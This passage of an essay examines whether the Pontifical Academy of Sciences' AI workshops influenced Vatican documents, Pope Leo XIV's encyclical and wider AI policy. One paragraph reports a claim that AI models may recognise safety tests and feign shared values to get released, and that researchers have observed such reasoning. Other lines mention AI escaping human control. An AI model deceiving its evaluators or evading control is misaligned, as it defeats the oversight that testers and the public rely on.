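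The Pontifical Academy for Life has come closer to what he asked for. On 30 October 2026 it held a dialogue on the future of AI with the Future of Life Institute, and members of the commission took part. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and admitted "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeeded. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also spoke, describes a small private meeting in his *Report from the Vatican* (2026) and says he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what the commission "might put forward".

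At least some of the commission's members have therefore heard the case for worrying about superhuman AI from scientists who believe it. But this was only one meeting, and it was hardly a neutral inquiry, since Russell, Tegmark and Marcus all wanted the industry to change course. Nothing connects the meeting with Levin's letter. Nobel laureates had also met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo that July, but they signed a declaration on a narrower subject, AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

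### How the 2016 judgement has aged

The academy's only well-known judgement on advanced AI is now ten years old. The 2016 signatories saw no evidence that a run-away intelligence was imminent, and said that AI "remains far from human". They were right about the first point, which concerned the near future as it looked then. The second is now much more out of date. By December 2025, as Hart noted, AGI might already have arrived, might be close or might never come, depending on how people defined it.

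The signatories' idea of testing software before its release also looks harder to carry out now. In the Catholic Futurist episode, Levin says that a model may recognise a test and pretend to share its testers' values so that they will release it. He adds that researchers have seen models reason this way in the laboratory. Such a model could pass a safety test and still pursue a goal with the "inhuman consequences" that the signatories feared. But deception in a laboratory test doesn't show that a run-away intelligence exists.

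Hassabis signed both the 2016 statement and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning about extinction. He may have changed his mind in between, but the two positions are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention long before it is imminent. The weakness of the 2016 judgement is that the signatories didn't say what evidence would change it or when to review it. The reassurance is missing from the 2021 chapter, and a consultation of the kind Levin wants would be an obvious way to update the assessment.

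### Enforcement and closeness to industry

The best-known complaint about the Vatican's work on AI is that nobody enforces the Rome Call. Slattery and Vukov wrote that the Call "offers little in the way of enforcement or accountability". Their example was Microsoft, one of the first signatories, which dismissed its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023, shortly before it launched Copilot. Anyone who thinks of the Vatican as a single body could easily mistake this for a criticism of the academy.

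This criticism doesn't fit the academy very well. Critics could compare Microsoft's conduct with the principles it had publicly endorsed, but the academy's signatories were giving advice, and no company broke a promise by ignoring it. The signatories had also asked for outside boards to evaluate technology, which is the kind of accountability that Slattery and Vukov find missing from the Rome Call.

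The academy is more vulnerable to the charge that it doesn't follow up on its own advice. Its 2019 conference was a chance to ask whether anyone had created an external board or a safety test since 2016. The 2021 chapter repeats some of the earlier recommendations and adds new ones, and the 2025 meeting moved on to children. Scholars did pay some attention to the 2021 book, which Russell Newman, of Emerson College and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reviewed that October for *The Political Economy of Communication*.

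Leo has since made a point similar to the critics'. He told the Academy for Life's guests in October 2026 that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions to put them into practice. He asked for "independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", in a passage that Marcus quotes and endorses.

One early critic of the Rome Call would have preferred the science academy to be in charge. In *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* (Mind Matters, 2020), Jay Richards, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, called it "odd" for the Academy for Life to take the lead "rather than, say, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences". He thought the Academy for Life should concentrate on matters such as abortion and euthanasia, and that Church officials produce platitudes when they stray outside their expertise. He didn't mention that the science academy had already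 held two meetings on AI. The first counts against his argument, because its participants had plenty of expertise and most of their recommendations were still very general.

Richards also suspected cronyism. The Rome Call encourages new forms of regulation, and he noted that two of its signatories were executives of Microsoft and IBM, large companies that might benefit from rules that hinder smaller competitors. He called this "an ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture". The worry is fair, but he inferred it from the signatures and cited no rule that had benefited either company.

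A similar worry about the academy would start with Hassabis. He and LeCun seem to have got praise for their own initiatives into the 2016 statement. He is now a member for life and runs Google DeepMind, so one of the scientists who can advise the pope on AI has a large stake in it. But he is one of up to 80 members, and an academy that excluded everyone from industry would lose many of the people who know the newest systems best. Levin told Hart that big technology companies had been flooding into the Vatican to promote their own priorities. Hart thought this credible but hard to verify, and the claim concerned influence on the pope, not the academy's workshops.

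Outside groups can also gain some of the academy's prestige by meeting in its villa. In June 2026, 70 people attended a Business Ethics Summit there on power and "high-impact technology". Corelations, a corporate communications firm in Rome, initiated the event. Boston College's *BC faculty discuss AI and the responsible exercise of power* describes it as taking place "at Vatican City's Pontifical Academy of Sciences", so a reader could easily assume that the academy had convened it. There is no sign that the firm has influenced what the academy says about AI.

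## Did the meetings change policy or the debate about AI risk?

The academy's AI meetings have left small traces: a footnote to a papal address, a seat on the Vatican's AI commission and perhaps a paper in the journal *Science*. None of these shows that a meeting changed a law, a company's conduct or Church teaching. A meeting could still have done so, since advice often goes unrecorded and the academy seems to have influenced a pope before, on climate change.

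### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of influence would be a citation of one of the academy's AI texts in a law, an official report or a papal document. The next best would be a record of a participant bringing an idea from a meeting into a decision, or a decision-maker saying that a meeting changed their mind. Proposing something first, or in similar words, doesn't show that the academy influenced a policy. By 2016 many people wanted AI to be safe, fair and under human control, so almost any later policy will resemble something in that year's final statement.

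The case for the academy's influence is stronger for its climate work than for its AI workshops. In May 2014 it held a workshop on sustainability with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. Veerabhadran Ramanathan, an atmospheric scientist and academy member who helped to organise it, spoke briefly with Pope Francis about how climate change harms the poor. The two academies met on the subject again in April 2015, and Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, spoke at the meeting. Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, came out that June. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a climate scientist who had contributed to the 2014 workshop, explained the science at the launch, and Francis appointed him to the academy the same week.

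People from the 2014 workshop could reach Francis while he was preparing the encyclical, and the Vatican publicly relied on one of them when the encyclical appeared. It is hard to say how much they changed, because Francis already cared about the subject and a separate Vatican office worked on an early draft. Cardinal Turkson, who was not yet the academy's chancellor, led that office. Francis didn't cite the workshop in the encyclical either, so a missing footnote in a text on AI doesn't prove that nobody listened to the academy.

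### Villani, software tests and children

Cédric Villani is the most likely person to have carried ideas from the 2016 workshop into national policy. He entered the French parliament in 2017, and the prime minister soon asked him to lead a study of AI. His report came out in March 2018, just before President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Villani proposed that experts audit algorithms, that designers assess whether their systems might discriminate, and that France set up an ethics committee open to the public. Villani and the other signatories in Rome had earlier asked for external boards and for tests that might cover racial prejudice.

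The two sets of proposals are alike, but Villani also had French and European sources to draw on. The French data protection authority had recommended auditing algorithms in December 2017, and the discrimination assessment followed the model of the privacy assessments in EU data protection law. His team also consulted hundreds of people. A link to the workshop is possible because Villani was there in Rome sixteen months before his report, but establishing it would take a reference to the workshop in the report or his own statement that it had shaped his thinking.

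The signatories' call for tests before release looks more prescient. Ten years later, the leading developers test their most powerful models before release, government institutes test some of them too, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. The tests now cover more than the signatories' examples of social impact and prejudice. Testers also check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and whether it deceives its users.

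The EU's AI Act and Britain's AI testing institute can both be explained without the academy. Testing a product before selling it is an old idea, and EU legislators based much of the Act on European product-safety law. Britain founded its institute in 2023, after chatbots had alarmed politicians. Demis Hassabis is the most interesting possible link, since he signed the 2016 statement and runs Google DeepMind, which tests its models. But he would have to credit the workshop himself to establish its influence, because the company's competitors adopted similar practices without attending.

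It is still unclear whether any UN, EU or national document cites the academy's AI texts, or whether the 2025 declaration on children has had any effect. Von Braun's idea of an AI council for every bishops' conference should be fairly easy to track, because a conference that set one up would probably announce it and might say where the idea came from. A new child-safety rule at a technology company would be much harder to attribute to the declaration, because parents, regulators and courts have also been pressing for such rules.

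### The footnote in *Antiqua et Nova*

On 28 January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence that Francis had approved two weeks before. More than 200 of its 215 footnotes have no connection to the science academy. Footnote 85, on the human choice of the aims that technology serves, cites Francis's address to the academy's plenary four months before the note was published.

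The plenary had some influence, since it gave Francis an occasion to address AI and the drafters then used what he wrote to the scientists. But they were not citing anything the scientists had told him.

The note cites expert sources, including Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, a UNESCO guide to generative AI in schools and an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI. It twice recommends a book by an AI research group in the culture and education department, one of the two departments that wrote the note. At least six footnotes cite Francis's 2023 speech to the Minerva Dialogues. The note does not cite the academy's 2016 statement or its 2021 book, though both would have fitted easily among these sources. The drafters may not have known them well, or may have preferred papal speeches and work by their own colleagues.

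*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, takes a position that some of the academy's own speakers would dispute. It says that AI can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think", and that even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". It also criticises the view that a mind is nothing more than its functions. Stanislas Dehaene, a member of the academy, thinks the evidence is compatible with consciousness arising from "nothing more than specific computations". The note is closer to the position of philosophers and theologians who wrote for the academy's 2021 book, but that position is much older than the book, so the agreement is poor evidence of influence.

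Autonomous weapons are another case where similar conclusions don't prove influence. The academy's 2021 chapter opposed the use of unsupervised lethal weapons, partly because the technology wasn't good enough. The Holy See's diplomats gave the UN a different reason in April 2024, in a statement quoted in *Antiqua et Nova*. They said such weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects", an objection that would still hold if the technology improved. Vatican diplomats were also raising the issue in Geneva by 2014, two years before the academy's first AI workshop, so the academy can't have originated the policy. It may have helped keep the subject under discussion in Rome.

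### The encyclical and AGI

Any influence the meetings had on the Church would matter most in *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026. At its presentation ten days later, Leo XIV (2026) said that it "was born from listening". He mentioned "scientists and engineers who work with sincere enthusiasm" on technologies that could relieve suffering, along with politicians, parents and teachers. This account comes from the person who made the decisions, but it is too general to show whether academy members were among those scientists.

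The launch gives a better comparison with *Laudato Si'*. Schellnhuber, who was on the platform in 2015, had taken part in the academies' climate meetings. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, the Vatican's account of the 2026 event, described a speech by Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a leading researcher on how AI models work internally. He spoke about the challenges AI poses and the need for constant dialogue and collaboration. His presence doesn't show that he shaped the text, or that the academy didn't. But by then the Vatican evidently had other ways of reaching AI researchers, whereas the academies had been one of its main sources of climate science.

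Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) has five chapters, covering Catholic social teaching, the promises of AI, truth and work, freedom, and war. None of its section headings is about AGI or superintelligence. The closest is one on transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to change or surpass human nature. The omission is striking because *Antiqua et Nova* had defined AGI only sixteen months earlier, as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* also mentioned the fear that such systems might one day "eclipse the human person", though it called the possibility hypothetical. It returned to AGI near the end, in discussing people who look to AI for meaning and risk making an idol of it.

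Anyone who agrees with John-Clark Levin that AGI needs its own inquiry has reason to be disappointed by this. A system that could do nearly all human work, or escape human control, would pose problems that a biased hiring tool doesn't. Sections on work, war and responsibility can cover some of them, but they give governments no guidance on whether to let a company build such a system.

Leo XIV's approach can be reasonably defended. Experts disagree about when AGI will come and how to define it, and an encyclical has to remain useful for decades. A principle that applies to every AI system doesn't depend on a forecast. In October 2026 Leo gave an example that an AI safety researcher could fully agree with. He said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people can't adequately foresee or control.

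The defence is incomplete. In the same speech, Leo cited the encyclical when he spoke of a responsibility to "reject" applications of AI where necessary. Rejecting one application, such as an autonomous weapon, is easier than rejecting a general system with thousands of uses, many of them good. A pause on AGI would require rejecting a general system, and the academy has published nothing since 2016 that would have helped Leo with the technical side of that decision.

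### Leo's address and the AI commission

Pope Leo XIV had an obvious opportunity to credit the academy's AI work when he received its members on 24 September 2026. He thanked Turkson, von Braun and the academy's council for organising the plenary, and called its theme timely because AI and robotics were transforming the world quickly. He argued that no technology is purely technical, because each reflects an idea of the human person and of the future people want to build. He said that as people gain more power to change the world, they must become better at judging what serves human dignity and at caring for those their choices may harm.

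In this part of the address, he relied on his own encyclical and didn't mention the workshops of 2016, 2019 or 2025, so he was presenting his own work more than acknowledging what he had learned from the academy.

Leo treated climate change differently, praising the academy's climate summits for bringing scientists together with young people, public authorities and religious groups. He thought such meetings could turn scientific understanding into practical action. According to El Catolicismo's *El Papa*, a report in the newspaper of the archdiocese of Bogotá, he encouraged the academy to continue along this path. A short speech can't include everything, but the contrast suggests that the climate summits had made more of an impression on him than the AI workshops.

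The academy is one of seven bodies on the Vatican's AI commission. At the commission's first meeting, in June, the members described their own activities and discussed guidelines for using AI within the Holy See. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which is coordinating the commission in its first year, published an account of the meeting. The account mentions the Rome Call and Francis's 2024 peace message as earlier steps, but none of the science academy's workshops.

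A seat on the commission gives the academy access, which can lead to influence later. The commission is still at an early stage. One of its first tasks may be to map what Vatican bodies have already done on AI, which could remind the people who write Vatican documents of the 2016 and 2019 recommendations. But its main purpose is coordination, so even a very active member would mostly influence the Vatican's own practice.

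### Dehaene's paper on machine consciousness

The meetings' most substantial trace in research may be "What is consciousness, and could machines have it?", a paper that Dehaene published in *Science* in October 2017 with Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider. Dehaene had given a talk with the same title at the academy's workshop eleven months earlier. The three researchers argued that a conscious brain broadcasts information widely and monitors its own processing, but that most AI of the time did neither and resembled the unconscious processing in a human brain.

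The paper has influenced the debate. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues cited it in a long report on how to judge whether an AI system might be conscious. They turned several scientific theories into lists of properties to look for in a system. One of these properties is a form of the global broadcasting that Dehaene studies. The academy included a version of the paper in its 2021 book.

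It is much less clear that the workshop deserves credit. Dehaene and two colleagues had published a model of the same broadcasting mechanism in 1998, almost twenty years before he presented the idea in Rome. The workshop may have given him a reason to apply it to machines, or he may already have been writing the paper and used the talk to try it out. An acknowledgement in the paper would show that the meeting was useful to him, but not that it changed what he wrote. Machine consciousness is also only loosely related to AI risk, because a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

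### Where safety advocates now go

The clearest contact between the Vatican and people worried about advanced AI was the Pontifical Academy for Life's dialogue with the Future of Life Institute in October 2026. The Associated Press described it as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to engage with experts in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

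Max Tegmark's case for a pause had been part of a conference at the science academy's villa two years earlier. This time, his audience included members of that commission. According to Catholic Culture, he said that strong moral leadership from the Vatican could help move AI onto "a better pro-human path". Stuart Russell wanted developers to give up their present course and build systems "guaranteed to remain under control". Valérie Pisano, who leads the Canadian AI institute Mila, said that people were mistaking the current path for an inevitable one. Marcus, who commented on the talks, agreed with her.

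The group met Leo later the same day. He said they seemed to share a certain unease about the development of AI, and thanked them for their concerns and proposals. The first of his five points, that the future of AI is not predetermined, was very close to Pisano's. But he was referring to passages of an encyclical he had published in May, so he can't have got the idea from her that morning. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He did not ask for a pause on AGI in any of the five points.

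The dialogue shows that safety advocates can get a hearing from the pope, but not that they have changed his position. They got this hearing through the Academy for Life, which was a natural partner because it had launched the Rome Call and already worked with technology companies.

One event isn't enough to show a lasting preference, and Levin still wanted one of the other two academies to run his consultation on AGI. The science academy may have been represented in October, because it belongs to the commission. Catholic Culture and the Associated Press both mention that the commission took part in the dialogue, but neither names the members who came.
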